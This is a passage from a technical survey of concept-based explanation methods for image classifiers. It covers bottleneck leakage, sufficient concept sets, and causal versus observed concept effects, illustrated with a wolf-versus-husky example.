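4. The network labels pictures it was not trained on. A program counts how often each motif occurs with each predicted label, and a naive Bayes model predicts the label from the motifs.

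The program also counts how often each motif at one level occurs with each motif at the next. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras treat the resulting graph as a Bayesian network with causal links.

The extra layer did not reduce accuracy, which rose from 91.59 to 91.88 per cent for one network on a standard set of small colour photographs. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras tested the explanations only on handwritten digits. Using motifs from the first level, naive Bayes matched the network's label for 9.8 per cent of the pictures, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The figure was 53.0 per cent at level five, 80.9 at level six and 99.6 at level eight. Naive Bayes may do badly at early levels partly because it ignores where a motif occurs, and short strokes and edges appear in every digit. The researchers seem to have used the same pictures for counting and testing, which may have raised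 the figures slightly.

The 99.6 per cent figure shows that the last level's motifs are almost enough to recover the label, which is unsurprising so close to the output. The network may still combine them differently from naive Bayes. Deleting the counting model wouldn't change the network's labels, so this part of ExplaiNet is a surrogate, even though the paper calls the whole system explainable by design.

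### Does building the explanation in make it faithful?

Chen and colleagues argue that building the concept model into the classifier helps, because an explanation fitted afterwards can match a classifier's labels while relying on entirely different features. This argument is sound for the second half of their own model, because anyone who knows the attribute probabilities and P(label | attributes) can compute the label exactly as the classifier does.

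The circuit is less reliable at answering questions about the attributes of a given class, such as "which attributes are common among animals labelled deer?" These answers also depend on P(attributes), which cancels out when the model classifies a picture. The third training stage optimizes only for correct labels, so nothing in that stage keeps P(attributes) accurate. The answers may therefore describe neither the data nor the classifier's predictions.

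The first half of the model is an ordinary neural network, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to the background instead of the attribute it is supposed to detect. Knowing exactly how "brown" affects the label is of limited use if the score for "brown" also depends on something else.

### Leakage

This is called leakage in the bottleneck literature, meaning that a concept score carries information that the concept itself does not. Suppose a bottleneck has forest as its only concept and is trained to predict both forest and the labels in the running example at once. It might learn the following scores.

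| Snow | Forest | Photographs | Forest score | Label from the bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 400 | 0.9 | wolf |
| yes | no | 100 | 0.4 | wolf |
| no | yes | 100 | 0.6 | husky |
| no | no | 400 | 0.1 | husky |

The forest score, rounded to yes or no, is right for every photograph. But a flexible label predictor can also tell from the exact score whether there is snow, and so get 90 per cent of the labels right, whereas it could get only 74 per cent right from forest alone. An occurrence table for this bottleneck would show P(wolf | forest) = 0.80 and P(wolf | no forest) = 0.20, and a reader would conclude that the classifier relies on forest. A user who corrected the forest score to 0 or 1 would also erase the information about snow.

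Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Task leakage occurs when a concept's score reveals more about the label than the concept's true value does. Here the score carries 0.53 bits about the label, while the true presence of forest carries 0.17. Leakage between concepts occurs when one concept's score reveals more about a second concept than the first concept's true value does.

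High concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict "male". The paper tests whether the learned scores predict the label better than the true concepts do, starting with the concepts least correlated with the label. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a bottleneck with random words in place of concepts can be about as accurate.

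The circuit model has some protection because, with the other attributes fixed, its label probability changes linearly with one attribute's probability, so it couldn't decode the four forest scores above. But attributes with many values leave more room to encode extra information, and the third training stage could use it. On animals, that stage raised accuracy from 68.5 to 87.3 per cent with the learned circuit and from 23.5 to 68.5 per cent with the rules. With the learned circuit, the most probable explanation still matched the true attributes for nearly all correctly labelled pictures. This is evidence that the top values are right, but not that the exact probabilities are. With the rules, the explanation matched less often on animals. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rules miss some relations, but attribute scores that had shifted to improve the labels could produce the same pattern.

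### Removing leakage, or accepting it

The simplest remedy is to round the scores before they reach the label predictor. In the forest example, this removes the leak and brings accuracy back to 74 per cent. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage still occurs with yes-or-no values, but it is weaker. For instance, an encoder can round doubtful cases in whichever direction helps predict the label.

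Xu and colleagues tested for leakage by training with fewer concepts. If a model stays accurate with very few, it is probably getting information from elsewhere. A version of the energy model with rounded concepts improved gradually as they added more, which they interpreted as a sign of less leakage. The full model can also predict labels directly from the image, bypassing the concepts, so this result is little help in judging whether the concepts explain its labels.

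De Santis and colleagues try to remove a cause of leakage. They suspect that concepts chosen in advance often lack the information a task needs, so they use a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from the trained classifier. A language model that can process images names each concept and marks whether it appears in up to 1,000 pictures. They then train a new bottleneck on these annotations and limit how many concepts can contribute to a decision. They report higher accuracy than earlier bottlenecks under the same limit. The limit stops hundreds of small leaks from adding up, but a single concept can still leak, as "forest" does above.

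Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list loses accuracy. In his experiment on birds, performance dropped more in bottlenecks that limited leakage when concepts were missing. He proposes training a model to give the right label even after a user has set all the concepts to their true values, so that corrections remain useful despite leakage.

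That is a good argument for a classifier that people will correct as they use it, but a weaker one for a classifier whose concept probabilities are supposed to explain its behaviour. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The forest example suggests otherwise, because a reader could predict every label given by a bottleneck that used only the true presence of forest, even though about a quarter of those labels would be wrong.

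## Concept combinations that are enough for a label

Most classifiers are harder to predict than a bottleneck that uses only whether the picture really contains forest, but a user can still ask which concepts are enough for a label when nothing else about the picture is known. A set of an input's features is logically sufficient if every input with the same values for those features gets the same label, and probabilistically sufficient if most such inputs do. The values can include absences, such as "no snow".

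### Enough for one prediction

Logical sufficiency is so strict that no set of concepts meets it in the running example, because each of the four groups of photographs contains both labels. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) relaxes this standard by using the same-decision probability, which is another name for Koriche and Bounia's local relevance. Logical sufficiency is the case where this probability equals 1.

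Computing this probability exactly is usually infeasible. It also treats a barely positive score and a confident one alike. Wang and colleagues instead look for the features with the highest expected prediction, which is the classifier's average score over inputs that agree on them. A high average guarantees a minimum same-decision probability:

same-decision probability > (average score − T) / (U − T).

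T is the score needed for the label, and U is the highest score possible given the chosen features. With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an average score of 0.85, the probability that an input's score reaches T exceeds 0.70. If only 70% of inputs or fewer reached T, the average would be below 0.85.

A probabilistic circuit learned from data supplies the distribution of the missing features. The search adds one feature at a time and keeps the best few sets of each size.

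On census data with 11 features, logically sufficient sets contained 4.3 features on average. Two features were enough for an average same-decision probability of 0.95, so requiring certainty roughly doubled the length of the explanation. Wang and colleagues also explained a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. Anchors, an earlier method that tests features by altering the input, had a target of 0.95 but reached 0.66. Wang and colleagues' method reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. This comparison favoured their method, because the circuit that guided its search also generated the test inputs. On the census data, Anchors did about equally well. Some of the chosen pixels were black ones where the other digit would have a stroke, so the explanation included missing strokes.

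In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) find sets of activations just before a network's last layer that are logically guaranteed to be enough for the predicted label. A program fixes some activations and gives each of the others the value between 0 and 1 that is worst for the predicted class. If that class still scores highest, the fixed activations are sufficient. Suppose a network chooses between wolf and husky, and wolf's score exceeds husky's by a + 0.3b − 0.4c, where a, b and c are activations. If a photograph has a = 0.9, the margin is 0.5 even with b = 0 and c = 1, so a alone is enough. The guarantee requires activations with known limits, which many current networks lack, and people may be unable to name what a responds to.

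### Enough on average

Koriche and Bounia's global relevance averages the local measure over all inputs. If a share p of a group of photographs is labelled wolf, two random members of the group have the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)². This gives the following values for the running example:

| Concepts known | Share labelled wolf in each group | Global relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
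| Forest | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Snow | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Snow and forest | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.82 |

Forest adds nothing once snow is known. The missing 0.18 comes from whatever else in the photographs affects the label. In Koriche and Bounia's own setting, the classifier sees only the listed features, so the full set has a relevance of 1. The task is to find the best set of at most k features.

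A greedy search, which adds the most useful concept at each step, can fail. Suppose a classifier chooses wolf when exactly one of snow and forest is present, and the four combinations are equally common. Each concept alone has a relevance of 0.50, the same as no concept, while the two together have a relevance of 1. The search would therefore gain nothing by adding either concept at the first step.

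The spectral explainer, Koriche and Bounia's algorithm, looks for combinations directly. It codes the two labels as +1 and −1 and writes the classifier as a weighted sum of terms, each of which involves some combination of features. If the features are independent of one another, then

relevance of a set = (1 + sum of the squared weights of all terms that use no feature outside the set) / 2.

For the exactly-one rule, the only term is the product of snow and forest. Its squared weight is 1, so the pair has a relevance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The algorithm has three steps:

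1. Run the classifier on random inputs, many of them in pairs that share some features, to estimate the total squared weight of large groups of terms. Split the groups with a high total and discard the rest, until only single terms with large weights remain.
2. Discard every feature that contributes little through terms of at most k features.
3. Try every set of at most k remaining features and return the one with the highest relevance.

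With a probability that the user chooses, the result is within a chosen distance ε of the best possible relevance.

All the tests used tabular data, not pictures. In one artificial task with 16 features, one feature was useful alone, but the label also depended on a hidden combination. The spectral explainer found the complete set in all 40 runs, while the greedy method usually picked the single useful feature and stopped. On nine real datasets, with small neural networks as classifiers, the spectral explainer found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. But the greedy method never fell short by more than 0.018 and took a fraction of a second. On the five datasets reported in detail, the spectral explainer took 4 to 41 minutes to find sets of five features.

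The guarantee was very weak in these runs. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, but relevance with two labels only ranges from 0.5 to 1. For a classifier of tic-tac-toe boards, the best three features had a relevance of 0.67, so any set of three would have met the guarantee. The good results are evidence that the algorithm works well, but the theorem does not explain them.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem for concepts. Snow and forest are not independent in the running example. If someone drew them independently and kept the label shares of the four groups, only half of the forest photographs would contain snow, and forest's relevance would drop from 0.62 to 0.50. The lower value better describes a classifier that ignores forest, but it is a worse guide to how well forest predicts the label of a real photograph.

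Independent draws can also produce impossible inputs. For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the best set of three features records whether a person is over 31, has more than two prior offences and is under 25. Drawing these features independently makes some people both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia leave dependent features to future work and suggest modelling them with Bayesian networks and probabilistic circuits.

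### An "or of ands" for each class

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, build class-level explanations from photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Their method changes the photographs instead of counting over them:

1. Choose some objects in a photograph and blur everything else. The chosen objects are sufficient if the score for the class stays at 95 per cent or more of its original value.
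2. Search for minimal sufficient sets, from which no object can be dropped. The search adds one object at a time and keeps the three most promising sets at each size. One photograph can have several minimal sets.
3. For all photographs with the same predicted label, pick the set that explains the most photographs. Then pick the one that explains the most of those still unexplained, and continue until none are left.

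The result is a list of combinations joined by "or". For one network's bedroom label, the combinations that applied to at least 3 per cent of photographs were:

bed (26%), or wall and bed (25%), or wall and background (7%), or wall and sofa (5%), or wall (4%), or wall, floor and bed (3%).

Listing "wall and bed" as well as "bed" adds information, because in 25 per cent of the photographs the bed alone did not preserve enough of the score. In ordinary logic, "bed, or wall and bed" would mean the same as "bed". Each percentage is the share of bedroom predictions for which a combination is a minimal sufficient set. It does not measure how many bedrooms contain a bed, or how often a photograph with a bed gets the label bedroom.

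Vasu and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, using scenes from ADE20K and objects divided into parts. Twenty combinations covered about 85 per cent of new photographs for the two classes they plotted, bedroom and street. Keeping a single minimal set left the score almost unchanged on average. For scenes, removing all the objects in the minimal sets left 11 per cent of the convolutional network's score but 31 per cent of the transformer's, so the transformer's score depends on much that its formula leaves out. Blurring creates unusual pictures, and the researchers plan to replace it with a generative model that fills in the removed objects.

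Coverage does not show that a formula separates one class from another. A wall can be enough for the label "bedroom" in one photograph and "living room" in another. For this reason, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), who used a similar method for parts of birds and cars in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, say that such explanations are not surrogates.

To separate the classes, Vasu and colleagues also build a single ordered list of concept combinations covering all of them, in which the first matching combination determines the label. At each step, the program adds the combination that causes the fewest errors. The lists matched the networks' labels for 74 and 76 per cent of new scenes, but only 50 and 53 per cent of the objects with parts. Vasu and colleagues say the 76 per cent corresponds to about 85 per cent of the network's behaviour, because the network is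 about 90 per cent accurate. But they also say that they score the list against the network's own labels. If so, dividing by the network's accuracy is unjustified, and the fidelity is 76 per cent.

### Erasing concepts from the activations

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, remove concepts from a network's activations instead of blurring parts of the picture. They define two kinds of explanation:

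- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the label when all the other concepts are erased.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the label when all the others stay.

Suppose a photograph keeps the label "wolf" as long as either snow or grey fur remains. Snow and fur are each an abductive explanation, and the only contrastive explanation is snow and fur together. If the label needs both, the two together are the only abductive explanation, and each alone is a contrastive one. Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one, and one of the search algorithms uses this overlap to find both kinds together.

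The concepts come from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Averaging CLIP's activations for several captions about snow gives a direction that represents snow. A linear map translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, and one of three procedures erases the unwanted concepts there. A second map translates the result back, and the last part of the classifier computes a label from it.

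Strictly checking whether a set of concepts is enough for a label would mean testing it with every combination of the remaining concepts. For a pair out of 200 concepts, that is 2¹⁹⁸ tests. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never turns the original label into a different one, so one test per set is enough.

To explain many images at once, the method groups those that share a behaviour, such as all trucks that the classifier mislabelled. An explanation's coverage is the share of images in the group to which it applies. Explanations with the same concepts are counted separately if a concept scores positive in the activations for one and negative for the other. The coverages don't add up to 1, because one image can have many explanations. In one search, correctly labelled cars had about 550 abductive explanations each.

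A few explanations apply to many images. For each of the four behaviours reported in most detail, at least one erasure procedure found five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger sets. The most frequent explanations were mostly stable across two halves of the images. However, the researchers left out images whose label changed even when the procedure kept every concept, so the results don't describe all the classifier's predictions.

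Some of the frequent explanations were strange. When CLIP was the classifier, "fairy" and "coal" were among the top five explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops. One explanation for ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Canizales and colleagues take such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant concepts. Alternatively, the direction derived from captions about fairies may also respond to something else in the pictures. Translation between two networks can't be the cause when CLIP is the classifier, though it may be for other classifiers.

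### Asking for a formula's details in ordinary language

Class-level formulas with dozens of combinations are hard to read, and this is the problem that GLARE, from Vasu and Mangannavar, addresses. It stores the explanations of single images in a relational database, a set of linked tables that a program can search. The main experiments used explanations of a network's scene labels, produced by the blurring method. A question then passes through four stages:

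1. A language model translates the question into SQL, a standard language for searching databases. It chooses one of 24 templates and fills in names such as "bedroom" and "bed". The templates cover percentages, rankings, objects that occur together, comparisons between classes and absences, among other things.
2. A program checks the query and runs it.
3. A second language model turns the result into sentences.
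4. The interface shows matching pictures with the important objects marked.

Vasu and Mangannavar trained the first model on 50,000 artificial pairs of questions and queries. They used the names of objects and scenes but no data from the database, so that the model would learn to write queries instead of memorising answers.

In one example, a user asks which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms. GLARE replies that walls do 80 per cent of the time and sofas 60 per cent. These figures come from 12 and 9 of 15 images, and the 95 per cent Wilson interval for walls is 55 to 93 per cent. The text reply omits the counts. It also sounds like a description of the rooms, although the database records which objects the explanations marked as important.

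The evaluation measured whether GLARE's queries returned the same results as the correct queries. The table gives the figures for the main version, which uses a 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Test questions | Correct results |
| --- | --- |
| New questions from the same templates | 95.2% |
| The same kinds of question about another dataset | 89.6% |
| Questions with spelling errors | 79.6% |
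| Questions with words missing | 42.6% |
| Familiar queries in unfamiliar wording | 45.1% |
| Queries of a kind absent from training | 19.5% |

A simple program that searched for fixed word patterns scored 74.4 per cent on the first test and 48.7 per cent on misspelt questions. Without the special training, the language model got almost nothing right.

The low scores matter most for ordinary users, who don't know the templates. Only 12 per cent of informally worded questions got the correct result, and none of those with a double negative did. Nearly all the failed queries still ran, because the model tends to fall back on the closest template. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but it can be worse for users than an error message, because they get a plausible number that answers a different question.

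None of these tests involved users, so the paper's claim that GLARE makes global explanations substantially more usable rests on how accurately GLARE translates questions. The tests did not measure whether people ask useful questions, understand the answers or learn anything about the classifier.

### What formulas and probabilities leave out

The exactly-one rule shows how differently these forms describe the same classifier.

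| Form | Description of the classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Global relevance | 0.50 for snow, 0.50 for forest, 1.00 for both |
| Formula for wolf | Snow (50%) or forest (50%) |
| Probabilities with one concept | P(wolf given snow) = P(wolf given forest) = 0.50 |
| Probabilities with two concepts | 1 with exactly one present, otherwise 0 |

Global relevance is the shortest correct summary of which concepts matter, but it doesn't show which values lead to which label. The formula shows two separate ways for a photograph to be labelled wolf. But it is built only from photographs labelled wolf and includes no conditions that a concept be absent, so a reader would expect wolf for a photograph with both snow and forest, which the classifier labels husky. The probabilities with one concept make snow and forest look irrelevant. The probabilities with two concepts are complete, but the number of combinations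 doubles with each additional concept.

Probabilities reflect exceptions better than formulas do. In the original example, suppose snow alone preserves the score in all 450 snowy photographs labelled wolf. The formula for wolf then starts with "snow (90%)". The 50 snowy photographs labelled husky don't affect this figure. If there were 5,000 of them, it would still be 90 per cent, but P(wolf | snow) would fall from 0.90 to 450/5,450 = 0.08.

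The formula for bedrooms shows that a bed alone is often not enough for the label, which P(bed | bedroom) can't express. But a user who reads that a wall is enough for 4 per cent of bedrooms still needs P(bedroom | wall) to know how often a photograph with a wall gets that label.

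## Whether the probabilities describe the classifier or only the data

In the running example, P(wolf | forest) is 0.74, although trees don't influence the classifier and only tend to appear with snow. This probability would change with a different set of photographs, even if the classifier stayed the same.

### Seeing forest and adding forest

Someone could test whether forest affects the label by editing trees into every photograph, changing nothing else, and running the classifier again. Setting a concept this way is an intervention, written do(forest). P(wolf | forest) is the share of wolf labels among photographs that already had forest, and P(wolf | do(forest)) is the share among all photographs after the editing.

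The occurrence table can replace the editing if it includes every confounder, which here means anything that both tends to accompany forest and affects the label. Snow is the only one in the example. One takes the share of wolf labels among forest photographs with snow and among those without, then weights these shares by how common snow is in the whole dataset:

P(wolf | do(forest)) = P(wolf | forest, snow) P(snow) + P(wolf | forest, no snow) P(no snow)
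= 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.50.

This calculation is called adjusting for snow. It also gives 0.50 for do(no forest), so adding or removing trees has no effect. The observed probability combines the same two shares with different weights, because 80 per cent of the forest photographs contain snow:

P(wolf | forest) = 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74.

Most of the forest photographs are also snowy, so selecting them selects for snow too, but editing trees into a photograph does not add snow. For snow itself, observing and intervening give the same probability, 0.90.

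The adjustment is well justified for the numbers that enter a classifier, because the classifier receives nothing else. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, derive it from a single causal assumption, that the inputs cause the output. In their example, a function returns the first of two yes-or-no inputs and ignores the second. The two inputs are always equal in the data. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain. The Shapley value, a common method of dividing such differences among inputs, gives each input 0.25 when calculated with observed probabilities. When calculated with interventions, it gives the first input the full 0.5 and the ignored input 0.

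Concepts are harder, because nobody can list everything that accompanies forest in photographs. If the table had no snow column, we couldn't adjust for snow, and the figure would remain 0.74. Adjusting with the earlier snow detector, which is right 90 per cent of the time, would still leave a false effect of forest, with adjusted values of 0.61 with forest and 0.39 without. The calculation also needs examples of each combination of forest and snow. If every forest photograph contained snow, P(wolf | forest, no snow) would be undefined.

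### How far apart the two answers can be

According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the difference between observing and intervening can in principle be arbitrarily large. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues measured this difference using images they could edit perfectly. Each image showed one red or green bar, and the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept was the bar's colour. The causal concept effect is the classifier's average output when the concept is set to "yes", minus its average output when it is set to "no". The observed difference compares the images that already had each colour.

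| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of recolouring | Observed difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

If horizontal and vertical bars are equally common, a perfect classifier that ignores colour would have observed differences of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 in these four datasets. The differences measured for the actual classifiers are hardly larger, although three of the four did use colour. Someone who saw only the last column would learn how the researchers had coloured the bars but almost nothing about the classifier.

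Real photographs are harder to recolour or rearrange, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that draws a picture from a class, a concept value and some random numbers. Changing only the concept value produces a pair of pictures, and comparing the classifier's outputs for the pair gives one estimate of the effect. For the bars, the estimates were within 0.05 of the true values. They also pasted an object into scenes of bathrooms and showers. When the object appeared in 99 per cent of bathrooms and 1 per cent of showers, the true effect was 0.69, the generator's estimate was 0.65 and the observed difference was 0.84. A second version, which edits an existing picture instead of drawing a new pair, gave a much less accurate estimate in this case, 0.35.

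The generator learns from photographs in which certain concepts tend to appear together, so an image generated to show a bicycle may also show a car. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Treating the class itself as the concept should give a large effect, and adding a meaningless mark at random should give almost none. On coloured digits, the first check gave an effect of 0.152, where they expected at most about 0.2, and the second gave 0.003. They add that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

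### Intervening inside the network

Researchers who edit pictures assume that concepts shape the input and the input determines the output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts this with the assumption that the input determines the concepts, which then determine the output. Under the second assumption, a researcher can change the concepts inside a network without changing the picture.

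An early method of this kind comes from Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. It has four steps:

1. At three or four layers, train an autoencoder that compresses the activations into a short code. Training penalises changes to the classifier's output much more heavily than changes to the activations. It also favours codes that are sparse and respond to connected areas of the picture.
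2. Run the pictures through the network, and set each feature of the code to zero at random with probability 0.1. Record what happens to the later features and to the output.
3. Average each feature over the picture and sort the averages into two intervals.
4. Fit a Bayesian network in which each feature depends on the features of the previous layer.

Berthier and colleagues' Bayesian network has a similar layout, but they filled its tables by observing a classifier without changing anything. Harradon and colleagues' tables include the results of deliberate changes. They measure a feature's effect as the label's probability when the feature is set to a value minus its probability when the feature is left alone, P(label | do(value)) − P(label). For a snowy photograph in the running example, snow's effect on the label "wolf" would be 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

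In a network that detects pedestrians, the largest average effect was 0.175. The effect was 0.097 for a feature that appeared to follow a person's outline and 0.0007 for one that appeared to detect feet. Harradon and colleagues conclude that visible feet may matter little for detecting a pedestrian. They named these features by looking at pictures with similar codes. They report no test of whether the Bayesian network predicts the classifier's response to a new change, and they call the work an early investigation.

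### Intervening in a surrogate

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) makes all its changes to concepts in a surrogate model. The user supplies the concepts and a causal graph that connects them to the classifier's score. For each input, a network estimates a starting value for every concept, and training pushes these values to be independent of one another. The surrogate computes each concept from its starting value and a weighted sum over its parents in the graph, then computes the score. To estimate the score without a concept, the method removes the arrows pointing to it, sets it to a low value and recomputes the score.

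The paper calls the resulting change in score the concept's total effect. But it also describes keeping the other concepts' values fixed, which would leave out any effect that passes through them.

Moreira and colleagues measured fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the classifier's. They tested one classifier that distinguishes warblers from other birds and others that detect fraudulent purchases. The table gives the fidelity, in per cent, for the bird classifier and for a neural network that detects fraud.

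| | Warblers | Fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same weights for every input | 94.3 | 96.6 |
| Weights chosen for each input | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Concept bottleneck trained to imitate the classifier | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| Network trained only to imitate, without concepts | 96.3 | 97.9 |

The second version scores so high because it receives the classifier's own score as an input when it chooses the weights. The other figures are also less impressive than they look, because warblers make up about 13 per cent of the bird photographs. If the classifier's scores were close to 1 for warblers and close to 0 for the rest, a surrogate that always answered 0 would have a fidelity of about 87 per cent.

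A more serious problem is that nobody ran the classifier on a changed input. Suppose the classifier relies on snow, and snow and forest always occur together in the data. A surrogate that computes the label from forest would match the classifier as well as one that computes it from snow, but it would wrongly predict that adding trees to a snowless photograph changes the label from husky to wolf. Only the causal graph can rule out this surrogate, and Moreira and colleagues mostly obtained their graphs with programs that search for causal structure in data. The method also assumes that the concepts fully account for the score, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

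### Would adding the concept change the label?

Among inputs that have neither the concept nor the label, the probability of sufficiency is the share that would get the label if someone added the concept.

Of the 500 photographs without snow in the running example, 450 are labeled husky and 50 are labeled wolf. Adding snow to all 500 should produce 450 wolf labels. If the 50 photographs already labeled wolf keep that label, 400 of the 450 husky labels must change to wolf, and the probability of sufficiency is 400/450 = 0.89. If all 50 change to husky, all 450 husky labels must change to wolf, and the probability is 1. The counts also allow anything in between, so the only way to determine the probability is to add snow to each photograph and check whether its label changes.

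*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* computes this probability with a causal model of how concepts affect one another, an image generator that alters a photograph to match a new list of concepts, and the classifier itself. The paper's examples use CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For people whom one classifier had labelled young, these changes produced the label old with the following probabilities:

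| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

Kim and colleagues' method can give a very different result. For women whom another classifier had not labelled attractive, moving the activations towards arched eyebrows raised the score for attractive in 99.5 per cent of photographs. When the generator added arched eyebrows to photographs of young women, the label changed in only 3.4 per cent of cases. Small rises in score could explain the gap between these figures, but not why removing arched eyebrows from women who had them changed the label more often, in 8.5 per cent of cases. The paper suggests that Kim and colleagues' score is influenced by other concepts that go along with arched eyebrows.

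The causal model matters when one concept affects others. Adding makeup to young women changed the label to attractive with probability 0.353 if no other concept changed, and 0.410 if the makeup could also change the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. The paper prefers the larger figure, the total effect, because the direct effect depends on which other concepts are in the list. For example, if the list contained every visible sign of age, age would have no direct effect.

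To get exactly 0.410, the researchers had to specify how makeup affects the other concepts. With only the data and the graph, the answer could be anywhere from 0.401 to 0.442. This range is narrow, but for rare combinations of concepts the range can be as wide as 0 to 1.

The graph is debatable because a language model helped decide the directions of the arrows, and the researchers treated age and gender as independent although they are correlated in CelebA. The generator also learned from the same photographs as the classifier. If two concepts always appeared together in those photographs, the generator might change both when it was meant to change only one. The explanation would then hide a bias it was supposed to reveal.

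### Pictures unlike any real photograph

The edited pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality than the others, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the changed labels. Their generator also represents age with only two values, so someone who is nearly old may come out looking younger even when the edit is meant to keep their age and change something else.

A small flaw in the edited images can make a concept that the classifier ignores appear to affect its output. Suppose that pasting trees into a photograph leaves a pale outline, and that the classifier treats this as snow in a fifth of the snowless photographs. The share of wolf labels among the snowless photographs would rise from 0.10 to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26, and P(wolf | do(forest)) would be 0.58 instead of 0.50. Pasting in an irrelevant object of the same size would reveal the problem, because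 it would have a similar effect.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe two general problems with deleting concepts. Greying out pixels or setting an activation to zero may not remove the concept completely, and may damage others. The altered input or activation may also be unlike anything in the network's training, which makes the output unpredictable. They cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features when it processes realistic ones.

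Changing activations directly has the same problem, because it could produce combinations that no picture can cause. Harradon and colleagues therefore edit an autoencoder's compressed code instead. They expect the autoencoder to keep the usual relations between activations, but do not report testing this. In Canizales and colleagues' experiments, some labels changed even when the procedure erased nothing.

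Adjusting for confounders requires a complete list of them. Editing the pictures does not, but it creates artificial pictures, so the results depend on the quality of the edits. Because the two approaches fail for different reasons, an effect found with both is much more convincing than an effect found with only one.

### When the observed figure is the useful one

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventions are the right basis for deciding which inputs were responsible for an output. But people also have other reasons to ask about a classifier. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether to explain the model or the data depends on the application.

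Suppose a wildlife office uses the classifier to sort incoming photographs, and they resemble the original thousand. The best estimate is that 74 of the next 100 forest photographs will go into the wolf folder. The intervention would give an estimate of 50, which is wrong here because it adds forests to random photographs, while the forest photographs the office receives tend to contain snow as well.

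*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes a similar point about people. In many applications the features are highly correlated, and individuals often can't change one without changing others. According to the paper, a preference for interventions puts understanding the model ahead of the context in which people use it. For example, a loan model might use income but not neighbourhood. Changing only the neighbourhood on an application would have no effect, yet the model may refuse far more people from one neighbourhood than from another. An auditor would want to know the observed refusal rates as well as the fact that changing the neighbourhood has no effect.

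Giving both numbers is most informative for the wolf classifier. A reader can learn from 0.74 and 0.50 together that forest predicts the label in photographs like these and that adding trees would not change the label.

### The same classifier with less snow

The wildlife office can rely on the 0.74 only while its photographs resemble the original ones. Suppose it collects 1,000 photographs in a warmer region, where only 100 contain snow. The classifier is the same, and forest still appears in 80 per cent of snowy photographs and 20 per cent of the others.

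| Snow | Forest | Photographs | Predicted wolf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 80 | 72 |
| yes | no | 20 | 18 |
| no | yes | 180 | 18 |
| no | no | 720 | 72 |

Some of the answers change a lot and others stay the same:

| Query | Original photographs | Warmer region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(wolf given snow) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(wolf given snow and forest) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(forest given wolf and no snow) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
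| P(snow given wolf) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| P(wolf given forest) | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| P(wolf) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| P(wolf after adding forest) | 0.50 | 0.18 |

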